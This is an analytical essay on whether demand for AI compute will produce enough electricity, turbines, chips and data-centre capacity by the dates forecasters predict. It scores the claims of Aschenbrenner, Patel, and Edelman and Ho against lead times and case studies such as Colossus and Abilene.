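# Does Demand Create Supply on Time? The Record of Past Technology Forecasts and What It Means for AI Compute

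## The argument and how to judge whether it held

AI compute is the stock of specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The chips sit in data centres and draw so much electricity that forecasters usually measure the stock in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Many forecasts of AI compute for the next five years far exceed what existing power plants, grid connections and chip factories could support, so their accuracy depends on whether enough new supply is built in time. Forecasters of electricity, semiconductors and telecoms faced the same question in earlier decades, and most of the dates they forecast for have now passed.

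Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the background to a scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and projects about 370 GW by 2031. These figures do not separate the computers from the cooling and other equipment on the site. The 340 GW that would have to be added is about a quarter of the generating capacity of the United States, which was 1,318 GW according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

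Making the chips also requires new machines. Europe 2031 assumes that around 700 EUV lithography machines will be in use by 2031. These machines, made only by the Dutch company ASML, print the finest chip patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could in theory make enough chips for 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031. The forecast is just under that limit, but the limit is itself a forecast because many of the 700 machines have not been built yet. Europe 2031's explanation includes no similar calculation for electricity.

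The usual reason to expect all this to appear is that the buyers want it badly and have the money. According to this demand-creates-supply argument, a physical shortage will not delay a forecast technology, because high demand will bring forth the missing supply in time. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, states it bluntly for American electricity, "The power constraint can, must, and will be solved." Only "will" is a forecast, since "can" is a claim about engineering and "must" expresses what the essayist wants to happen.

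### The four premises

The argument sounds like a single step, but it needs four things to be true.

1. The demand is real.
2. The price signal reaches producers who can expand.
3. The build time is shorter than the forecast horizon.
4. If one input stays scarce, another route exists.

Demand is real if buyers will take the forecast quantity, when it comes, at a price that covers its cost. Announced projects are weak evidence of this, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), expects some of the data centres now in planning never to be built. Money spent is better evidence. The IEA puts capital spending by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects 75% more in 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier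 labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This rise shows that users want more compute than exists today, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will want in 2031.

The price signal to electricity producers should be strong, because power plants are cheap next to the computers they feed. The rating agency Moody's expects American data centres to need 45 GW of new generation through 2030 at a cost of $110 billion, or about $2.4 billion per gigawatt, as The Straits Times reported in *America's AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects a leading machine for 2030 that draws 9 GW and contains $200 billion of hardware, or about $22 billion per gigawatt. A buyer could therefore pay double for the power plant and add only about a tenth to the total cost. Still, a producer has to believe the signal and be free to act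 on it. *Situational Awareness* (2024) criticises TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, for planning for AI growth of "only" 50% a year. A regulated utility may believe a demand forecast and still need approval to build.

Build time is easy to underestimate because people often quote only the construction time. The relevant figure is the lead time, which runs from the decision to buy or build something to its working delivery. According to CSIS, a gas plant can be built in as little as a year, but in 2025 gas turbine makers had orders stretching past 2028. A plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030, which is a lead time of about five years. For chip factories, *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years. A forecast made in 2026 for 2031 therefore leaves two years to spare for a three-year factory and none for a five-year one,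 unless somebody has already ordered it.

When producers cannot expand or cannot build quickly enough, the argument can still hold through substitution, which means meeting the need with a material, machine or method that does not depend on the scarce input. In Memphis, the AI company xAI faced a long wait for grid power, so it rented mobile gas generators and accepted far higher running costs, according to CSIS. The whole industry may not be able to do the same. The IEA calculates that a data centre making its own gas power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. Because that equipment comes from the same busy turbine makers, the IEA doubts that this route is faster at scale.

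If demand is real, the remaining conditions have to hold for every input at once. A Stanford course page describes AI compute as a chain of dependencies in which usable compute "grows only as fast as its weakest link". That link is the bottleneck, the input whose scarcity limits how fast the whole build-out can proceed at a given moment.

The inputs to AI chips differ greatly in how much supply could be diverted from other customers. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video, cites supply-chain figures for the four largest designers of AI chips in 2025. They used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and about 90% of its high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, the part that does the calculating. Logic producers could in principle turn other customers away to serve AI, which at the extreme would multiply the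 supply of logic for AI by eight without new factories. Doing the same in packaging would yield only about 11% more, and any increase beyond that would require building new capacity.

The bottleneck can also change. In 2025, CSIS called electricity the binding constraint on American computing capacity. By October 2026, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel) suggested that memory and logic chips might replace it in 2027 or 2028. So showing that the power will arrive doesn't settle when the computing capacity will, because that may then depend on the supply of chips.

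### Short-run and long-run supply response

Supply response is how much more producers deliver over a stated period when price or orders rise. The period matters because the same industry can respond much more over several years than over a few months. Suppose the price of a product doubles. Within a few months, existing factories might add night shifts and make 10% more. Economists would divide that 10% by the 100% price rise to get a short-run response of 0.1. Over several years at the same price, producers might double their factories and output, a long-run response of 1.

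Shortages develop when demand grows while new factories are being built. Suppose demand for a product is 100 units a year and doubles every year, existing factories can make exactly 100 units a year, and a new factory takes three years to build. The table excludes any extra output from night shifts.

| Year | Demand | Capacity if producers build for today's demand | Capacity if producers build for demand three years ahead | Demand if growth stops after year 2 |
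|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 100 | 800 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 200 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 400 | 3,200 | 400 |

Cautious producers, who build for the demand they can see, end up doubling their capacity every year, just as demand does. But each quantity that buyers ask for arrives three years late, so after the first three years these producers never supply more than an eighth of current demand. Someone who looked only at growth rates would miss this shortfall.

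Bold producers, who build for the demand they expect, cannot prevent the shortage of years 1 and 2 either, because nothing ordered in year 0 can deliver before year 3. From then on they meet demand in full, but only because in year 0 they ordered new capacity equal to seven times what the whole industry had, based on a forecast. If growth stops after year 2, they own capacity for 3,200 units in year 5 and can sell only 400. This is overshoot, in which supply built to meet a shortage arrives after demand has slackened and leaves capacity idle. The cautious producers would have reached 400 in year 5 and lost nothing.

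The risks of overshoot and late supply are therefore in tension, because a producer who has lived through an overshoot has good reason to wait for firm orders, and waiting delays supply. This makes the premise about producers harder to satisfy than it looks. They need to see the high price and also believe it will stay high after they finish building.

The doubling in the example is, if anything, slow for AI. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. Over the three years it takes to build a chip factory quickly, that is roughly sixteenfold growth. Part of the growth comes from better chips, so the number of factories need not rise nearly as much.

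### Right about the quantity, wrong about the date

The slip is the time between the forecast date and the actual date, and comparing Europe 2031's estimate with an earlier forecast gives something similar. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the world would have 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. Europe 2031 started from that work but judged that shortages, mainly of EUV machines, would slow growth from about 2.2 times a year now to about 1.25 times by 2031, so it estimated 370 GW for 2031. If growth continued at that final pace, the stock would pass 435 GW about nine months later, a slip of about a year and three quarters from the 2030 forecast. The older forecast could still be defended as right about the quantity, but the delay would matter to anyone who had signed contracts for 2030.

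The IEA's outlook is similar. Bottlenecks make the more aggressive scenarios for data-centre electricity use less likely in the near term, but investment in removing those bottlenecks raises the chance of higher use after 2030.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the forecast quantity was growing. If a forecast grows by a factor *g* each year and the real quantity follows the same path *s* years late, then on the forecast date the world has 1/*g*^*s* of the forecast amount. At 2.2 times a year, a one-year delay leaves 45% of it. At 3% a year, which is about what CSIS expects data centres alone to add to American electricity demand, a one-year delay leaves 97%, and few people would notice. The same power plant delay can therefore have little effect on the accuracy of an ordinary electricity forecast but make an AI forecast badly wrong.

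Timing matters within a project too. CSIS reported in 2025 that the operators of the largest data centres could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned. The chips had arrived on schedule but could not be used until the power was available. A forecast also needs a date so that it can be tested. The claim that supply will eventually catch up with demand can never be proved false, because any shortage, however long, might still end next year.

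### The scoring rule

The same four questions apply to each historical case. Was demand as large as forecast? Did supply reach the forecast quantity? How long was any delay? What happened to the price?

The quantity in question is the final service that users wanted, and the scarce input matters only as a means to it. For AI, that service is computing, and gigawatts are a rough measure of it. Suppose the world has only 200 GW in 2031, rather than the 370 GW forecast in Europe 2031. If chips are by then 1.85 times as efficient as the forecast assumed, users still get all the computing it predicted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found performance per watt improving 1.34 times a year, so closing the gap would take about two years of progress beyond what the forecast already assumed.

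Now suppose that no such improvement comes and the world has 200 GW. Price helps to explain why. Supply fell behind if chip rents are high and customers are waiting, whereas demand fell short if rents have collapsed and data centres stand half empty. These cases have opposite implications for the argument, and the quantity alone is not enough to distinguish them. High prices also drive some buyers away, which makes demand look smaller than the forecast. Those buyers count as unserved demand if the shortage raised the price. Where a regulator fixes the price, a queue is the next best evidence. CSIS found new sites waiting up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the world.

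The answers lead to one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Demand | Quantity of the final service |
|---|---|---|
| Held | As large as forecast | Available by the forecast date, through more of the scarce input |
| Held by substitution | As large as forecast | Available by the forecast date, through a different material, machine or method |
| Late | As large as forecast | Available after the forecast date |
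| Failed | As large as forecast | Never available: builders abandoned the attempt or buyers gave up waiting |
| Untested because demand fell short | Smaller than forecast | The shortage never had to end on schedule |

Substitution counts in the argument's favour, because the argument is only that users will get the service, by whatever means. A case can still be judged "held" if the price rose, but the rise belongs in the record because the forecast may have assumed cheap supply. "Late" covers delays from a few months to decades, so the length of the delay has to be given with the verdict.

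The "untested" verdict affects the final count the most. In a hypothetical set of ten cases, four held, three came late and three never faced the demand that forecasters expected. The argument's success rate is 40% if the untested cases count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% if they are left out. Leaving them out is fairest when judging a claim about supply, but the report still has to list them next to the rate, because anyone who relied on those forecasts was wrong about the future.

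## The view that supply will arrive in time

Several analysts think the difficulty of getting enough power is overrated, although CSIS called electricity the tightest limit on American computing. Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in a December 2025 newsletter, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Optimists say that the United States has plenty of natural gas and that many of its power plants stand idle for much of the year. They also say that AI companies earn so much from each gigawatt that they can buy expensive equipment when the cheap kind has sold out.

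### Gas for a 100 GW cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness (June 2024) that the necessary supply is physically possible. He extended the growth trend of the largest clusters, groups of linked chips that can train a single AI model, and projected that one would draw 100 GW by about 2030. Running all year, it would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of American electricity production. He proposed to fuel it with gas and calculated what that would require.

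1. The Marcellus and Utica shale, a gas field around Pennsylvania, produces about 36 billion cubic feet a day. That could run almost 150 GW of simple generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use their exhaust heat to drive a second turbine.
2. About 1,200 new wells would supply the cluster.
3. One rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs would need ten months. The Marcellus had about 40 rigs at work in 2024 and about 80 in 2019.
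4. Gas plants cost under $1,000 per kilowatt, so 100 GW would cost about $100 billion. Combined-cycle plants take about two years to build.

His estimate of 1,200 wells is too low by his own figures. He assumes that a new well produces 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, so 1,200 wells would produce 12 billion, enough for 50 GW of simple generators or 83 GW of combined-cycle plants. A 100 GW cluster would need 1,440 to 2,400 wells, which 40 rigs would take 12 to 20 months to drill. He also says that two new wells a month would replace the gas used. At his figure of 20 billion cubic feet over a well's life, it would take 22 to 36 a month, which would occupy 7 to 12 rigs.

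Neither correction weakens his conclusion much, because the region had 40 more rigs in 2019 than in 2024. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, likewise concludes that the country could produce the extra 10% to 20% of gas it projects power plants will need, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

The estimates for the plants have proved less accurate. Aschenbrenner did say that turbines would be harder to get than gas. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that by June 2026 buyers were waiting three to four years for a gas turbine, against about 18 months historically. It puts the whole development of a gas plant at four years or more, and up to six for some combined-cycle plants. Aschenbrenner's two years covered construction but not the wait for the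 turbine. At the 2026 pace, a company that decided to build in June 2024 would get power between mid-2028 and mid-2030. His date was still possible, but only for buyers who ordered almost at once.

The cost of a large combined-cycle plant has also risen, to about $1,500 per kilowatt. At that price, 100 GW would cost $150 billion, still a small part of a cluster that Aschenbrenner priced at more than $1 trillion.

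A single 100 GW machine now looks unlikely by 2030, when Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs to draw 4 to 16 GW. The gas calculation still matters for the industry as a whole, because Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centres to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030.

Aschenbrenner called the remaining barriers "entirely self-made". He blamed climate commitments, environmental review and the regulation of utilities and transmission lines for turning a few years of work into a decade or more. If he is right, his forecast depends on governments changing their rules in time, and high electricity prices do not make them do so.

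### What buyers can afford

SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel made the financial case for power in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He explained that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that doubling the price of electricity would raise this to about $1.50. He doesn't extend the argument to chips, because he expects the supply of ASML's lithography machines to cap chip output by 2030.

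SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included. His ten cents an hour therefore works out to about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price for a large American customer. Power makes up about 7% of the chip's hourly cost before the electricity price doubles and 13% afterwards.

Patel also said that buyers could pay $3,500 per kilowatt for generating equipment, against $1,500 for a combined-cycle plant, and add only a few cents an hour. For 1.4 kilowatts the difference is $2,800, or 6.4 cents an hour over the chip's five-year life, before interest. If the owner also installs 70% more capacity than the site draws, the top of the IEA's range for data centres that make their own gas power, the extra cost rises to about 14 cents, a tenth of the chip's hourly cost. Spreading the cost over only five years is a harsh assumption, since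 power plants usually last for decades.

Rents leave far more room than that. Patel had seen AI companies pay as much as $2.40 an hour for an H100 on contracts of two to three years. At that rent, the price of electricity could rise from 7 cents to nearly 80 cents per kilowatt-hour before the owner's margin disappeared.

Speed is also worth a lot of money. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimate that a company renting out AI computing takes in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, opening a 200 MW site six months early would bring in at least $1 billion, while gas engines for the site would cost about $400 million.

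Buyers can afford the power, but that does not show how much equipment the factories will make. If every buyer bids for the same turbines, the price determines who gets them and the total stays the same. Patel's argument depends on expensive equipment being easier to get than cheap equipment.

### Sixteen makers

Patel says it is. Only three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, but he counted 16 makers of gas-fuelled generating equipment. He said data centres had ordered hundreds of gigawatts from them in total. Some adapt jet engines, others build piston engines like those in ships, and Bloom Energy makes fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it.

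Pandey and colleagues compared these options in December 2025. In the table, the cost of a large combined-cycle plant comes from Patel's interview, and the wait for its turbine comes from Ontiveros and colleagues.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for equipment | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | $1,500 | 3 to 4 years | 24 to 30 months |
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18 to 36 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
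| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 12 to 18 months | Up to 10 months for the larger ones |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Depends on Bloom's output | Weeks |

Buyers who choose the smaller machines can therefore cut years from their wait for a few hundred dollars more per kilowatt, which hardly changes the cost of an H100. By late 2025, 12 suppliers had each won more than 400 MW of orders for on-site gas power at American data centres. Some were new to the business, including Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet and sold 1.2 GW of turbines before it had finished testing them.

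Some of the 16 makers rely on the same suppliers. Four Western firms cast most of the blades for gas turbines of all sizes, and they also supply jet engine makers. Piston engines run cooler and need little of the rare alloys used in those blades, and fuel cells have no blades, so these two add most clearly to the total.

Announced production is also well below Patel's forecast that each type of equipment will supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade. Bloom expected to reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, it would make 8 GW from 2027 to 2030. Boom planned 3.2 GW in total for 2027 to 2029.

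Events since then have supported Patel's forecast. Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that getting round the shortage of large turbines had proved "far easier than many had feared", and they saw many more turbines for sale on the secondary market. But Patel co-wrote the report, so it is not an independent check.

### Power made on site

Data centres have so far had enough power to grow very quickly. The size of the largest AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. But Pandey and colleagues point out that the large sites opening in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. Newer projects face a queue for grid power, which many developers avoid by generating their own power on site, known as behind-the-meter generation.

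xAI's rented generators in Memphis were the model. The 16 MW gas turbines could start within weeks of delivery, and with 34 truck-mounted engines alongside them the company had 100,000 chips running in four months. Most developers who have copied xAI see their generators as a bridge. The site runs on its own gas until the grid connection arrives, and the generators then become its backup.

A site without a grid connection needs spare generators so that a single breakdown doesn't stop the computers. VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of engines for a Texas data centre with 1.4 GW of computers. Most of the extra capacity powers cooling and other equipment, and 10% to 17% is spare. Some buyers now accept less reliability to avoid this cost. Meta builds many of its AI data centres without backup generators and designs them to run 99% of the time, which allows about 88 hours of outages a year.

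Developers had announced more than 100 of these gas plants at American data centres by October 2026, with over 115 GW of capacity, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The research firm Cleanview found that only 4.9 GW was operating and another 15.8 GW was under construction, together about 18% of the total. Developers announced most of the plants after the start of 2025, and equipment alone can take one to three years to arrive, so few could have been running by October 2026.

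On-site generation works, but it supplied little of the industry's power in 2026. The 4.9 GW would cover less than a quarter of the data centres that Ontiveros and colleagues expected to open in the United States that year. They expect on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028.

Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it still needs regulatory approval. An air-pollution permit can take a year or more, even in Texas. xAI ran some of its Memphis turbines without permits and is still fighting over this in court. When Tennessee was slow to approve a later plant, the company built it across the border in Mississippi. Developers who can choose between states can often find a faster regulator, which is one reason to expect on-site generation to grow.

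Labour is harder to replace. Patel's interviewer noted that the 1.2 GW site Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers. At that rate, 100 GW would take about 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel agreed that labour was a huge constraint. He expected wages to double or triple and factories in Asia to ship whole sections of data centres ready to plug in. He trusted the industry to solve the problem "through capitalism and human ingenuity on the timescales required", which is the argument that demand creates supply. He gave no estimate of how many workers the factory-built sections would save.

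### The idle grid

Some of the power could come from existing plants. Grid operators need enough capacity for the hottest afternoons of the year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. The United States generates about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 485 GW, or 37% of the capacity that CSIS counts. Not all of the remaining capacity is available, because solar and wind farms cannot run on demand and plants need repairs.

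Patel estimates that enough batteries and rarely used power plants to cover peaks in demand would free 20% of the grid, about 200 GW, for data centres. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025), a Goldman Sachs article, gives a lower figure of 76 to 126 GW for companies that can pause their use for a few hours when the grid is under strain. *Here's How We Can Power the AI Boom* (Kaufman, 2025), an article on a Duke University study, quotes a simpler version, "100 gigawatts more data centers in the United States by doing absolutely nothing."

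Long and Lee's estimate applies only to customers who will give up grid power when demand peaks. For customers who want power at all hours, Ontiveros and colleagues find almost no spare capacity on American grids in 2026 and a shortfall by 2027, after allowing for peak demand and required reserves. PJM, the country's largest grid, fell about 6.5 GW short of its target when it bought capacity for 2027–28. ERCOT, which supplies 90% of Texas's electricity, forecasts that it will not be able to meet demand in summer 2028, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

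Data centres could cover the shortfall by running their own generators at peak times. Ontiveros and colleagues describe such arrangements emerging in Texas, although they expect on-site power to matter more than flexible demand. Patel concedes that the regulation needed to make idle grid capacity available is "not easy".

Flexible demand appeals even to people who doubt that equipment will arrive in time. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* forecasts years of shortages of transformers, transmission lines and gas turbines, and recommends demand response, in which customers cut their use at peak times, as a quicker way to get power. But a flexible data centre still needs a grid connection. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, utilities have promised power for 2027, then moved the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage switches were not available.

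### Spending as a precedent

Aschenbrenner compared AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of American GDP, with earlier building programmes to show that it was possible. British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 totalled about 40% of GDP, or roughly 4% a year. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money from 1996 to 2001. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each reached about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years.

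These figures counter the objection that nobody could raise so much money, but they do not show whether anyone delivered a forecast quantity by a forecast date. The railway and telecoms totals come without the mileage or capacity that investors expected by a given year, so they cannot be scored as "held" or "late", and the telecoms boom is better known for the capacity it left unused. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany but tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

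In 1961 President Kennedy publicly set the goal of a moon landing before the end of the decade, and the Apollo program met it in July 1969. But NASA was a government agency buying a small number of spacecraft for its own use, so Apollo's success is weak evidence of how quickly an industry can supply many competing buyers.

Spending can also rise faster than supply. At $1,500 per kilowatt, rather than Aschenbrenner's figure of $1,000, the same money buys a third less gas plant capacity. According to Pandey and colleagues, Siemens Energy has prioritized raising prices over expanding its factories.

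The turbine industry is a more useful precedent because its record is measured in gigawatts delivered. Between 1997 and 2002, American power companies ordered turbines in bulk, partly because they expected the internet to use a lot of electricity. GE shipped more than 60 GW in 2001, two and a half times the 24 GW a year that its successor GE Vernova has promised to reach. Turbine makers have already produced at roughly the rate that the optimistic forecast requires.

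The orders collapsed soon afterwards, a second slump followed from 2017 to 2022, and the makers are now cautious. GE Vernova is adding staff and machines but no factory space. Wärtsilä, which makes ship engines and has signed contracts for 800 MW at American data centres, prefers to wait and see whether the demand lasts. The four firms that cast turbine blades are much smaller than the companies they supply and would lose the most if they expanded and the orders stopped again.

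## The view that supply will arrive late

Supply can come late even when every producer is willing to expand, because a big project takes longer to finish than a small one. Edelman and Ho (2025) argue this about AI compute in an Epoch AI essay, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. They accept that money can buy far more compute, but argue that each tenfold rise in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, so growth slows as spending increases. Ho also co-wrote the newsletter that called power an overrated bottleneck. The two positions are compatible because a solvable shortage can still take years to solve.

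### A year for every tenfold rise

The estimate rests on what a company has to do to get compute at each scale.

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
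| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Customers can rent up to a few thousand chips from cloud companies within days, but Meta waited six months when it bought 10,000. Upgrading a chip factory takes longer because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then has to install them and reduce the share of faulty chips. Building a chip factory in the United States takes about two and a half to three years, or four to five by Edelman and Ho's estimate, which includes permits and planning.

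A straight line through the midpoints of these rows rises by almost exactly one year per tenfold increase, or about nine months without the last row. That row depends least on any one AI company, because TSMC builds factories for all its customers and can start one before a particular buyer needs it.

Longer lead times slow growth only if they also delay the next order. Edelman and Ho expect that delay because nobody knows how much revenue larger AI systems will generate. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho think investors will instead pay for a tenfold increase and see what the resulting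 products earn before deciding on the next one, so a longer lead time would also delay that decision.

### From 2030 to 2035

The essay uses OpenAI as its example, which had about $15 billion of compute in September 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, reaching $1 trillion, or 67 times as much, would take log 67 ÷ log 2.2 = 5.3 years, until roughly the end of 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

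Their rule alone gives a delay of 1.8 years, not five, because a 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold steps and each step adds a year to the lead time. This assumes that OpenAI and its suppliers place their orders on the old schedule, in which case the trillion-dollar stock arrives in 2032.

A date of 2035 requires assuming that each year's growth must wait out its own added lead time before the next year's growth can start. The added lead time rises steadily from zero at $15 billion to 1.8 years at $1 trillion, so it averages 0.9 years. Over 5.3 years of growth, the delay is 5.3 × 0.9, or 4.9 years. Edelman and Ho write that the added lead times "accumulate", which fits this assumption.

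The 2035 date assumes that the two or three years it already takes to build a data centre will go on overlapping from one site to the next, but that none of the additional months will. That assumption is too strong. According to the table, a company with $15 billion of compute already needs data centres that take two or three years to build, yet OpenAI was more than doubling its compute every year. It could do that only because work on the next sites began before the last ones were finished. Investors may well become more cautious as the sums grow, but then their caution would cause most of the delay, and building time would account for less than two years of it.

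Edelman and Ho are also uncertain how steeply lead times rise. Near the end of the essay, they say lead times might rise by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", but their own rule is a year. The table below applies all three figures to the same starting point. The amounts in brackets are what OpenAI would have when the trend reaches $1 trillion.

| Lead time added per tenfold | Delay if orders overlap | Delay if orders wait for one another |
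|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 years ($340 billion) | 4.9 years ($215 billion) |
| 8 months | 1.2 years ($460 billion) | 3.2 years ($285 billion) |
| 4 months | 0.6 years ($650 billion) | 1.6 years ($440 billion) |

Even the mildest case leaves OpenAI with a third less compute than the trend predicts. Under the one-year rule, the two readings give trillion-dollar dates three years apart, but on either reading OpenAI has at most about a third of the trillion by the date the trend would reach the full amount.

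A delay in compute could also cause a longer delay in what AI can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which builds partly on the essay, examines the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If compute grows as OpenAI projected, agents would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than that trend suggests. The result assumes that growth in compute drove most of the earlier progress.

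### Four months in Memphis

Colossus is the obvious counterexample, and Edelman and Ho raise it themselves. xAI reports in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built Colossus in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months. Satellite images broadly confirm the building time. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work starts on 24 April 2024 and 100,000 H100 chips are running by 2 September, 131 days later, with 139 MW of power for the computers alone. xAI says it then doubled the cluster in another 92 days, but Epoch AI dates the 200,000th chip to about 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000.

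xAI saved time by using things that already existed. It turned down quotes of 18 to 24 months for a new building and moved into an empty Electrolux factory that had 15 MW of industrial power, according to R&D World. Besides its rented generators, it leased a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. Four projects doing the same at once would have used all of it, so the method could not have worked for the whole industry. The city also agreed to the project with a haste that alarmed people in Memphis, Fortune (2024) reported, although the local utility expected it to use up to a million gallons of water a day. The permanent power supply came much later, and builders were still working on the third substation in October 2025.

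A company that builds quickly may still be subject to the one-year rule. The delay depends on how much the lead time grows with scale, and a lead time that starts at four months instead of two years can still grow. xAI's next site in Memphis allows a rough check. Land clearing began on 28 February 2025, and by 15 June 2026 the site had 946 MW for the computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That took 15 and a half months, about 11 months longer than the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1, and the hardware and buildings cost nearly seven times as much. The lead time therefore grew by about 13 months per tenfold rise in cost. Two sites built by one company cannot establish a general rate, but they do not contradict Edelman and Ho's.

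xAI was still much quicker than its rivals. SemiAnalysis estimated that at Colossus 2 it did in six months what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. And the company did not have to wait for the whole site. It had 239 MW of computers running in October 2025, less than eight months after the land clearing began.

### Overlapping orders

OpenAI's Abilene site also opened in stages. Its first building took 16 months from land clearing to operation, and the third and fourth took about the same, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Crusoe overlapped construction of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that all of them were running by November 2026, 29 months after work began. Building them one after another at 16 months each would have taken almost 11 years. Edelman and Ho had allowed for such overlap by choosing a figure near the low end of the range for very large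 data centres. They also point out that builders sometimes use the first building to find problems before committing to the rest, so part of the work still happens in sequence.

Overlapping does not prevent delays. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of total site power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Epoch AI later estimated that Colossus 2 reached 1 GW between April and mid-June, and Abilene around the start of November. These delays are short for projects of this size, but they matter because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A site growing at that pace would have about two-thirds of its planned capacity if it ran four months late.

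The expected date for one large project, Meta's Hyperion data centre, has instead moved earlier. Edelman and Ho expected it in late 2029 or 2030 and used it as an example of a lead time of four to five years. A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gave 2028 as the projected completion date. Meta began clearing the land in December 2024 and had no computers running there by the autumn of 2026, so 2028 is still a forecast.

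Buyers can also shorten the wait by ordering before they see the results of the last expansion. Edelman and Ho note that a developer can apply for permits before it has funding. AI companies have gone much further. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast more than 10 GW for 2027. In April 2026, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google. If orders had waited for one another as the 2035 date requires, OpenAI's growth would have slowed from 2.2-fold to about 2-fold in the first year. Instead, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* still put the growth in OpenAI's spending at threefold a year and Anthropic's at fourfold.

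Some of this growth comes from compute that would otherwise have gone to someone else. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which had cost about $12.9 billion to build, and expected to be using it within the month. Edelman and Ho's scale implies that a company needing that much compute would wait two or three years. Anthropic avoided that wait by renting chips that already existed, so the deal did not add to the world's supply.

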